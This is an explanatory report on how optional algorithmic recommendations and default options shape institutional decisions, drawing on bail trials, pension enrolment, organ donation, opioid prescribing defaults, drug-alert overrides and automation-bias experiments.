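# How Defaults and Low Override Rates Give Optional Recommendations Institutional Influence

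## How optional recommendations can shape many decisions

An algorithmic recommendation is an action, such as "detain" or "approve", that a computer program proposes to a person who may reject it. Courts, welfare offices, police forces and hospitals give such recommendations to their staff, and companies give them to customers. Economists, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists study how much these recommendations change what people do, and whether the change is for the better.

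A clerk in a welfare office might see each benefit application alongside a recommendation to grant or refuse it. The clerk can reject any recommendation, and does so in about one case in 25. The clerk therefore decides each individual case. It is less clear who decides how many applications the office refuses in a year. The clerks influence that total, but so do the analysts who built the program and the manager who set the threshold between "grant" and "refuse". Polish job centres are a real example, as clerks there seldom departed from what a computer proposed.

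### Prediction, recommendation, default and automation

The word "algorithm" covers several different arrangements. The economist Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, placed them on a spectrum with four steps:

1. A person decides without any output from an algorithm.
2. The person sees a prediction, which is an estimate of something, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. It does not propose an action.
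3. The person also sees a recommendation, and may reject it.
4. Rules based on the algorithm fix the outcome. This is full automation.

Predictions and recommendations are easy to confuse because a recommendation usually comes from applying a simple rule to a prediction, but that rule contains a value judgement. Suppose a model puts a person's risk of reoffending at 35%. Someone has to decide whether 35% counts as high, and whether the same threshold should apply to violent crimes. Lowering the threshold identifies more people who would do harm, but also wrongly marks more people as dangerous. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, therefore treats the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical. Albright makes the same point about the whole step from prediction to action, noting that identical predictions are consistent with many different recommendations.

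Dane County, Wisconsin, separates risk scores from recommendations unusually clearly. The Public Safety Assessment scores an arrested person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate formula then combines these scores with other factors, such as the county's resources and tolerance of risk, to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). Another county could keep the scores, change the formula and give its judges different advice about the same people. Kentucky did something similar in 2011, when it added recommendations to risk levels that judges could already see. Albright found that the recommendations by themselves made lenient bail decisions more common.

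A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. If the clerk has to type "grant" or "refuse" into an empty box, the recommendation beside the box is only advice. If the box already contains "refuse", or if the refusal letter goes out on Friday unless the clerk stops it, the recommendation is also the default, and it takes effect even when the clerk has not opened the file. Albright's spectrum has no separate place for this arrangement, which lies somewhere between advice and full automation. Designers can also require an active decision. In the model in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), the algorithm can withhold its recommendation in some cases so that the person has to decide.

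### Agreement and influence

An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that people override, and adherence is the share they follow, so an override rate of 4% means adherence of 96%. Influence is the change in outcomes that the recommendation causes. Neither rate measures it, because some people who follow a recommendation would have made the same decision anyway. To estimate influence, a researcher also needs the baseline agreement, which is how often people would have made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

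Suppose the clerk's office decides 100,000 applications a year and overrides 4% of the recommendations, so 96,000 decisions match. If baseline agreement was 85%, then 85,000 decisions would have matched without the recommendations, which raised agreement by 11,000 cases. If baseline agreement was 96%, the recommendations did not raise it at all. The office's records would look the same in both cases. In the second, the program may be a waste of money, but the low override rate is not a sign of harm.

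The figure of 11,000 is a net count, so it equals the number of changed decisions only if no recommendation ever pushes a clerk away from the action it proposes. McLaughlin and Spiess examine this assumption by asking what a person would do on seeing each possible recommendation, and on seeing none. The answers fall into four types. People may *ignore* the recommendation and decide the same way throughout, *comply* with whichever one they get, *defy* it by doing the opposite, or *change* their decision whenever any recommendation appears, whichever way it points. McLaughlin and Spiess rule out the last two as implausible responses to a reasonably designed tool. If some clerks do defy recommendations, the net gain of 11,000 could consist of 12,000 decisions that moved towards the recommendation and 1,000 that moved away.

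Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County. The judge received the recommendation in a random selection of hearings. In the others, the judge decided without it, and the researchers worked out what it would have been. The table shows how often the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in each group.

| Recommendation | Judge disagreed without seeing it | Judge saw it and overrode it |
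|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 56.7% (195 of 344) | 48.4% (162 of 335) |
| All cases | 30.1% (284 of 943) | 24.5% (232 of 948) |

The judge thus agreed with the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% of cases when it was shown, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Someone with records only from the cases where the judge saw the recommendation would find that the judge followed the tool three times in four, but could not tell that most of this agreement would have happened anyway. The overall override rate of 24.5% is also a poor guide to either kind of case, since the judge overrode about a tenth of the recommendations to release and nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

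The trial also showed that a recommendation can change who receives a harsh decision while barely changing how many people do. The judge imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the recommendation and in 25.6% with it. The judge agreed more often with both kinds of recommendation, which moved some people towards cash bail and others away from it, and these changes largely offset each other.

Online shopping has the same gap between agreement and influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used natural experiments in Amazon browsing records. For the products studied, it attributed only a quarter of clicks on recommendations to the recommendations themselves. That figure is an upper bound, because shoppers would probably have found products they already knew about another way.

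### Moving a threshold

The total is most vulnerable to changes in the rule that turns predictions into recommendations. Suppose the manager of the welfare office moves the threshold so that 10,000 of the 100,000 recommendations switch from "grant" to "refuse", and clerks follow 90% of the recommendations in those 10,000 cases both before and after the switch. They would refuse 1,000 of these applications before the switch and 9,000 after it, an increase of 8,000.

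In general, if *N* is the number of cases, *s* the share whose recommendation switches, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ the rates of adherence in those cases before and after, then the clerks refuse a share 1 − *a*₀ of the switched cases before the change and a share *a*₁ after it. The rise in refusals is

*N* × *s* × (*a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1) = 100,000 × 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 8,000.

Clerks override 1,000 of the 10,000 switched recommendations before the change and 1,000 after it. If they also override 3,000 of the other 90,000 each year, the override rate for the whole office stays at 4%. Clerks sign all the additional refusals, though none of them chooses to make the office stricter.

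If the clerks had kept granting the same 9,000 applications, they would have had to override 9,000 new refusal recommendations, and the office's override rate would have risen from 4% to 12%. An override rate that stays the same when many recommendations reverse is therefore strong evidence of influence, while a low rate in a single year is weak evidence.

In McLaughlin and Spiess's scheme, if clerks can only ignore or comply, the term in brackets, *a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1, is the share of cases in which they comply, here 80%. In the other 20%, the clerk ignores the recommendation, and half of those applicants would get a grant and half a refusal whatever the screen showed. The calculation assumes that clerks would be as willing to comply after the rule changes, but they may not be. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that people interpret a single recommendation in light of how the tool behaves overall.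 A manager who notices that a program recommends hiring everybody will treat "hire" differently from one whose program recommends only a few people. Similarly, clerks who notice many new refusals might start to check them.

### Errors that do not average out

A recommendation that reaches every clerk also changes how mistakes add up. When clerks work alone, one may be too strict with the self-employed and another too lenient with students. Over thousands of decisions, these errors partly cancel in the office's total, although the affected students and shopkeepers still got the wrong answer.

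How far they cancel depends on how closely they move together. Let each of *n* decisions contain an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has *n* terms of σ², one for each error, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean error:

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

For 1,000 independent errors (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.03σ. With a correlation of ρ = 0.25, it is about 0.50σ, which is some sixteen times as large and about the same as for four independent errors. A bigger office would hardly reduce it, because the variance of the mean cannot fall below ρσ².

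Clerks' errors have a correlation of 0.25 if a quarter of the variance comes from a common source, such as a recommendation they all see, and the rest comes from their own quirks. This can happen even if the clerks don't follow the recommendation slavishly. The formula covers only errors that average zero. If every clerk leans towards refusal, averaging doesn't remove that bias, even when ρ is 0.

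*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) re-examined data from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which thousands of people made predictions that were later checked against events. Forecasters who had received the same training shared no more errors than forecasters with different training. Teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not have caused the difference. Still, the results suggest that sharing information aligns people's mistakes more than sharing a method does, and a recommendation on every clerk's screen gives all the clerks the same information.

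Buying programs from different suppliers may not make their errors independent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to three language models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging the three models removes about as much error as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors coincided more among the more accurate models.

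Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of its applicants. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm ranked applicants with a language model it had picked at random, about 20% got none. Part of that gap would exist even if all 20 firms had perfect judgement, because they would turn down many of the same unsuitable people.

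Correlated outputs lead to correlated decisions only if people follow them. Spiro looked for signs of the models' errors in forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, before and after the release of ChatGPT, and found none. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to them, unlike a hurried clerk.

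Researchers call reliance on one algorithm across many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that it can lower the quality of a group's decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone, and even without unexpected shocks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) accepts part of this case. It doubts that monoculture shuts the same people out everywhere, but finds the loss of information a more compelling objection.

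Shared recommendations can also make decisions more consistent, a benefit the formula leaves out. *Man and machine* reviews studies that found extreme differences between judges in asylum and immigration cases, even where courts assigned the cases at random. Although harsh and lenient judges cancel out in the statistics, an applicant's outcome can still depend on which judge hears the case. A shared recommendation can narrow these differences. Whether that is an improvement depends on how good the recommendation is and whether people still catch its mistakes.

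### Ways of studying overrides

Researchers and auditors have five main ways to study what people do with recommendations:

- Decision logs show how often people override each kind of recommendation, but they do not show what those people would have decided without it.
- A change in the recommendation, while the prediction stays the same, can show influence, provided that nothing else changed for the same cases at the same time.
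- Random assignment, which shows the recommendation in some cases and withholds it in others, measures influence most directly, though only for the tool, the rule and the people in the trial.
- Comparison with later outcomes can show whether overrides improved decisions, but one of the two possible outcomes in each case stays out of sight.
- A planted-error test, which inserts a known wrong recommendation, shows how often reviewers catch it but gives no estimate of how far correct recommendations sway them.

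Logs are the cheapest way to study overrides and the usual starting point. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations in its *Human review* guidance to record when a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. The reasons matter because a count of overrides doesn't show whether a clerk spotted an error or disliked the applicant.

The effect of a recommendation is hard to measure on its own because institutions often introduce the prediction and the recommendation together. Even in Kentucky, where the risk calculation stayed the same, the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, so Albright had to separate the effect of this requirement from the effect of the recommendation.

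Using later outcomes to evaluate decisions raises the selective labels problem. A court can see whether a released defendant commits a crime, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Comparing jailed defendants with released ones who have the same recorded history is unreliable, because the judge may have jailed them for something that the records omit. Some researchers address this by studying courts that assign cases at random to strict and lenient judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can learn how such defendants behave.

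In their trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe how many people given cash bail would have behaved well on a signature bond. That number equals everyone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, minus those who got one and did behave well. Court records show the size of the second group. Random assignment makes the first group equal in size, on average, in the hearings with and without the recommendation, so it cancels out when the researchers compare the two sets of hearings. They could therefore estimate the difference in error rates without knowing either rate. They found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

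Outcome data can also mislead because judges often weigh factors other than predicted risk, such as the seriousness of the offence. If a judge jails someone the tool rated low risk, evidence that the person would have stayed out of trouble does not by itself prove that the override was wrong.

Planted errors avoid the problem of missing outcomes because the tester knows the right answer in advance. They are the most direct check for automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking it, even when it is wrong. They cannot detect the effect of a moved threshold, because the extra refusals are not errors under the office's new rule. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for organisations that want to be sure human review is meaningful. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*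 (2025) contrasts this kind of empirical test with simple checklists, which require far less expertise. In such a test, overseers would monitor a system for a set period while researchers observe whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly.

Airports already run planted tests routinely, though on people who search for threats rather than people who review recommendations. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reported that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these fakes. But when 51 officers rated a sample of the images, they rated 34% as unrealistic in some way. In some, a gun passed through the heel of a shoe, and in others it lay on top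 of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. Officers who recognise a fake by such signs may score well on the test and still miss a real weapon.

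## Default options in pensions, organ donation and hospital software

Some of the best measurements of influence come from settings without an algorithm. An employer can enroll new staff in the pension plan unless they refuse, and a government can count people as organ donors unless they object. One choice of default then affects thousands of people, much as one threshold does in the welfare office. Because these defaults change on known dates, researchers can compare people who faced different defaults.

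### Pension enrolment

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, in which workers pay part of their wages into a retirement account and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Workers had to sign up under the older arrangement, but with automatic enrolment the employer signs them up with a preset contribution rate and fund. They can change either or leave the plan.

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after a switch to automatic enrolment. Among those hired under automatic enrolment, 86% took part, compared with 50% of those who had to sign up, according to *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021). About half therefore agreed with joining even without the default, which added some 36 percentage points.

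The new participants' other choices are even stronger evidence of influence. A substantial share of them kept both the preset contribution rate and the preset fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. Most of those who kept it would therefore have saved differently, or not at all, under the old rules. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

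Later research found a much smaller effect on long-run saving. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) covers nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions ("auto-escalation"), or both. The researchers compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they took the amount accumulated in the account by departure, subtracted what leavers typically withdraw in cash, and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the remainder.

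Extrapolating from first-year contributions, and assuming that 85% of employees accept auto-escalation, gives an average increase in saving of 2.6% of income. The full calculation gives 0.6%, or $300 a year instead of $1,300 for someone earning $50,000.

Part of the gap closes because employees who have to sign up often do so later, and they then raise their contributions faster than employees whom the firm enrolled. Choi and colleagues cite an estimate from 46 other plans that automatic enrolment stops adding to the total contributions of workers who stay after their first year. For many of these people, the default had more effect on when they started saving than on whether they saved.

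Job changes remove much of the rest. Many workers leave before they have a right to keep the employer's matching money, and leavers cash out 42% of their balances. The calculation assumes that leavers behave the same way in their next job, under the same kind of plan. The sample of nine firms is also small, though Choi and colleagues point to similar withdrawal and forfeiture rates in much larger samples.

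Auto-escalation was a surprisingly weak default. In 21 plans that used it, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The older figure of 85% came mostly from data that ended before the first increase was due, so it counted people as accepting an increase before it took effect. Acceptance also varies with the setting, and was about 60% in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company. In the United Kingdom, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum default contribution went from 2% to 8% of income, but workers who opted out also lost a growing employer contribution.

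A default can thus have a large effect on a choice but a small one on the outcome the choice was supposed to improve. For savers, the effect can fade because they get many later chances to change their decisions. A clerk who accepts a recommended refusal usually sees the file once, so whether the effect fades depends on whether the applicant appeals or applies again.

### Organ donation: consent and transplants

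Organ donation is the most famous example of a default, and it shows that many factors can affect whether a recorded choice leads to a donation. In an opt-in system, people become donors after death only if they agreed while alive. In an opt-out system, the law presumes that they agreed unless they registered an objection. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates in 11 European countries. The rate averaged about 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries, according to the summary in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024).

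The 15% had done something to become donors, while the 98% includes everyone who had never thought about the question. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which changing the answer took one click. When donation was the default, 82% of participants chose to be donors, compared with 42% when it was not. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79% chose to donate. Compared with that third group, the opt-out default raised consent by only 3 percentage points, while the opt-in default lowered it by 37.

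Consent is also an early step toward a transplant. A potential donor has to die in circumstances that leave the organs usable, in a hospital with staff who can arrange the donation, and in many opt-out countries the family can still refuse. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of actual donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16%, although consent rates had differed more than sixfold.

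Even that estimate relied on comparing countries that differ in religion, road deaths, hospitals and much else. Dallacker and colleagues instead followed five places that switched from opt-in to opt-out: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds that a person became a deceased donor rose by about 2.7% a year under either default. That trend adds up to about 30% over ten years, so comparing the years before and after a switch would wrongly attribute existing growth to the new default. After they adjusted for the trend, the switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds, with an interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. Donations also did not start to grow faster after the switch.

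*Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), a review of earlier studies, interprets the evidence more favourably, but it treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends that governments invest in the services that obtain organs. The two works disagree less than their titles suggest, since both consider the default unlikely to have much effect in a country that lacks transplant coordinators or where families usually refuse.

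The default may also affect decisions it does not cover, such as whether to donate a kidney while alive. Living donors supply about 39% of kidney transplants worldwide. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (2025), Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. The table gives the estimated yearly change in donors per million people.

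| Country | First full year of opt-out | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | 2006 | +5.22 | −4.90 |
| Wales | 2016 | +4.92 | −3.64 |
| England | 2021 | −3.25 | −7.41 |
| Netherlands | 2021 | +1.61 | −2.20 |
| Scotland | 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55 |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59 |

The average 7% rise in deceased donors is not statistically significant, but the 29% fall in living donors is. Three of the six countries switched during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted transplants everywhere but perhaps not equally, so their figures are less reliable than those for Wales or Argentina. Living donors still fell in all six.

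Güntürkün and colleagues think that people in opt-out countries believe the organ shortage is over. In a survey, they told Austrians that 99.5% of Austrians were registered donors and Germans that 36% of Germans were. The Austrians were less willing than the Germans to give an organ to a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger, but just as willing to give one to a close relative. Austria and Germany differ in more than their donation laws, but experiments that randomly assigned people to imagine an opt-in or opt-out policy also supported the explanation.

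### The size of the effect and its causes

Pensions and organ donation are the two best-known cases of defaults, but they are probably not typical. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary.

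Suppose that people choose option A over option B if their leaning towards A is above zero, that these leanings follow a bell curve, and that the population would split evenly without a default. Making A the default shifts the curve up by half of *d*, and making B the default shifts it down by the same amount. With *d* = 0.68, about 63% choose A when it is the default and 37% choose it when B is. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the researchers' own plain account in Behavioral Scientist, gives the same gap of roughly 27 percentage points. It describes the effect as at least twice as large as that of other strong behavioural interventions, such as letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'.

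They tested three explanations for why people stay with a default:

- *Ease*: keeping the default takes less effort than changing it.
- *Endorsement*: people take the default as a sign of what the institution thinks they should do.
- *Endowment*: people treat the default as something they already have, and giving it up feels like a loss.

Defaults had larger effects in studies whose design involved endorsement or endowment. Ease made no detectable difference. That is surprising if inertia is the main cause, but keeping a default is nearly always easier than changing it, so the studies may have varied too little in ease to show its effect. For a clerk or a doctor, endorsement could include a motive that shoppers lack, since following the institution's suggestion may protect them professionally if something goes wrong.

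The strength of people's preferences also affects how well defaults work. Defaults worked less well in environmental decisions, where opinions are strong and divided, and better in consumer choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite search engines as an example of something few people care about deeply, and Google has paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars to be the default search engine in their browsers.

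Effects vary widely around this average. The confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83 describes uncertainty about the mean across studies and is much narrower than the range of effects a new default might have. An interval that extends 0.15 either side of the mean implies a standard error of about 0.077. With 58 studies of roughly equal weight, the standard deviation between studies is then about 0.077 × √58, or 0.58. Two standard deviations either side of the mean run from about −0.5 to 1.8. White and colleagues report that the actual results ranged from about −0.5 to 2, and that the study characteristics and causes Jachimowicz and colleagues examined accounted for only 6.7% of the variance.

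Some defaults have backfired. White and colleagues cite a study that asked parents whether their sons should be vaccinated against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. When parents had to opt in, 75% agreed, but only 52% did when vaccination was the default. In another study, consumers who distrusted the seller moved away from the defaults. People who take a default as a sign of what someone else wants can resent it.

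Published studies may also exaggerate the average effect, because journals are more likely to print striking results than null ones. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of "nudges", small changes to how institutions present choices, and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for publication bias and got an average of 0.04 (interval 0.00 to 0.14). The pool mixed defaults with other techniques such as reminders and labels, so a corrected average near zero does not mean that defaults do nothing. The size of the correction is a good reason to give more weight to payroll records, and to trials whose designs researchers published before analysing the results, than to an average of small experiments.

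### Time to decide

White and colleagues suspected that defaults work mainly on people in a hurry. They gave online workers a 10-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity, with either donating or keeping the money as the default. In the first experiment, 50% donated when donating was the default and 48% when keeping the money was. But making donation the default raised donations among people who decided in less than 1.6 seconds and lowered them among people who took longer than 3.9 seconds.

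Quick deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways, so the next experiments randomly assigned people either two seconds or unlimited time to decide. The table shows the share who chose to donate.

| Experiment | Time | Donation was the default | Keeping the money was the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (119 people) | Two seconds | 73% | 31% |
| Second | Unlimited | 50% | 57% |
| Third (222 people) | Two seconds | 86% | 32% |
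| Third | Unlimited | 74% | 57% |

With unlimited time, the difference was not significant in the second experiment and fell just short of significance in the third. A preregistered fourth experiment, with 637 people from a representative American sample, and an analysis pooling all the experiments supported the same conclusion.

With only two seconds to respond, some participants may have kept the default because they couldn't move the mouse to the other button in time. If so, the experiments show the effect of running out of time and are weak evidence of what people find persuasive. Haste doesn't easily explain the pension results, since new employees have weeks to opt out, but most people who stay in a default pension fund have probably given it very little thought. A clerk with 40 files to close by Friday may also give a default little thought.

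### Pre-filled quantities in electronic prescribing

Doctors using hospital software are in a situation closer to the clerk's, because they are trained staff who make the same kind of decision for other people many times a week. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the number of tablets may already be filled in, though the doctor can change it. The number matters for opioid painkillers because a larger first prescription carries a higher risk of later addiction, and patients often keep the leftover tablets.

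*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in the Bronx, New York. The researchers published their trial plan before analysing the data. They set the default for new opioid prescriptions to 10 tablets at half of the sites and kept the old settings, usually 30 tablets or an empty box, at the rest. The trial covered 21,331 patients and 490 prescribers.

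At the sites with the new default, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1%. It also rose at the other sites, where the software had not changed, from 28.4% to 36.0%. Doctors were already becoming more cautious with opioids, so without a control group the default's effect would have looked about twice as large as it was. After adjusting for differences between sites, doctors and patients, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the default raised the share by 7.6 percentage points and reduced prescriptions by about two tablets each. The effect did not fade over 18 months.

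The trial shows that a default can have influence even when doctors often override it. At the sites with the new default, doctors still prescribed more than 10 tablets in 46% of cases, so they overrode the default at least that often, but it still changed the total number of tablets prescribed. A doctor who is hesitating between 10 and 15 tablets may accept the default of 10, even though one who wants 30 will enter 30.

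It is less clear whether the change helped patients. The total opioid dose over the 30 days after the first prescription did not differ significantly between the two groups of sites, perhaps because some patients came back for more. Repeat prescriptions rose by 4.8 percentage points more, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more, among patients on stronger, more tightly controlled opioids than among those on weaker ones. This analysis was exploratory, but the larger increases are what one would expect if 10 tablets were too few for some people in severe pain.

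Doctors may also ignore a default that is too low. Bachhuber and colleagues cite a randomised study by Montoy and colleagues in which a default of 10 tablets led to larger first prescriptions, on average, than a default of 12. Perhaps doctors who found 10 plainly inadequate prescribed their usual number instead, while 12 was close enough to leave unchanged.

Most hospitals that tested lower default quantities for opioid prescriptions did not tell their staff, partly for fear that doctors would deliberately override the new default. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* that their emergency department instead announced by email and in staff meetings that the default would fall from 20 tablets to 12. The average prescription fell from 14 tablets to 12. The change was smallest among physicians,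 who had already averaged about 12, and largest among physician assistants, who had averaged nearly 15.

The department had no control group, so some of the drop may have other causes, and the announcement may have taught staff something about safe quantities. Even so, the announcement did not cancel the effect. The starting average was 14 tablets, so staff had often been choosing fewer than the 20 in the box.

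### Why doctors dismiss drug alerts

The same prescribing software also displays an alert recommending that a doctor reconsider an order for a drug that may interact badly with another, or to which the patient has a recorded allergy. Doctors reject most of these recommendations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which the overall override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, or 92%.

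In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors later checked the records to judge whether the overrides were justified. The results varied widely between kinds of alert and between hospitals.

| Kind of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
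| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Doctors who overrode an allergy alert were usually right to do so, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. At some hospitals, doctors should have paid more attention to kidney alerts. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. An 80% override rate could therefore reflect good judgement for one kind of alert and a danger to patients for another.

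Doctors override many alerts because real hazards are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 orders are dangerous, and that the software flags 90% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones. It would produce 90 correct alerts and 990 false ones. A doctor with perfect judgement would override 92% of them, the same rate as in Medina. A doctor who overrode 92% at random would dismiss about 83 of the 90 correct alerts. After enough false alarms, people stop reading the alerts, which hospital researchers call alert fatigue. This can also happen when software asks someone to approve one action after another.

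Pre-filled quantities and alerts also differ in timing and effort. A pre-filled quantity is on the screen before the doctor has settled on a number, while an alert typically appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, when that choice already feels like the doctor's own. In both cases, it is easier to leave the order as it is. Keeping a pre-filled quantity takes no effort, and changing it takes a few keystrokes. The doctor can often dismiss an alert with a click or a stock reason, but following it may mean finding another drug, checking that one too and explaining the change to the patient.

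No trial among these studies gave doctors the same advice as both a default and a warning, so the contrast might partly reflect the content of the advice. Giving up a drug altogether is a much larger concession than prescribing 10 tablets instead of an intended 15. But the contrast is hard to reconcile with the claim that people simply obey computers. Doctors in the Bronx often kept a default number that no one had tailored to their patient, while doctors in Medina rejected nine in ten warnings about the patient's own drugs. Automation bias is still possible, since someone who dismisses every warning may still fail to check a pre-filled dose.

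A dismissed alert can still affect treatment. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* combined an analysis of one alert system with a survey of its users. Doctors overrode most of the alerts, yet 88.4% of respondents rated the system moderately to very useful. Some may dismiss an alert to finish the prescription, then stop one of the drugs or order an electrocardiogram later. The log records these cases as overrides, even though the alert changed the patient's treatment.

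## Automation bias in experiments, from flight simulators to medical AI

Hospital records show that doctors dismiss most drug alerts and keep many default quantities, but the records rarely show whether anyone checked the computer's advice first. Experimenters can test this by having the computer give wrong advice on purpose.

People who rely on an automated aid can make two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, such as when a program misreads an applicant's income and recommends "refuse", and the clerk refuses. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag, such as when a program fails to detect a forged payslip and the clerk misses it too.

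### Students and pilots in simulated flights

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button.

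Half of the students also had an aid that announced these events and the action to take for each. The experimenters told them that the aid could give wrong instructions or miss events, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Each student faced 100 events. The aid was correct for 88, missed six, and gave instructions that the gauges or map contradicted for the other six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

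The unaided students did better on the events where the aid failed, but the totals in Skitka's NASA report show that the aided students did better overall. Skitka and colleagues, however, summarised the result by saying that the unaided students performed better.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct, with aid | Correct, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
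| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 follows from the other figures in its column. Unaided students received no false instructions, so they could not make commission errors.

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. At those rates, it would have had no net benefit if it had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming the students became no more careful. This calculation counts every event equally, but in a real aircraft, one unnecessary engine shutdown could matter more than a dozen prompt button presses.

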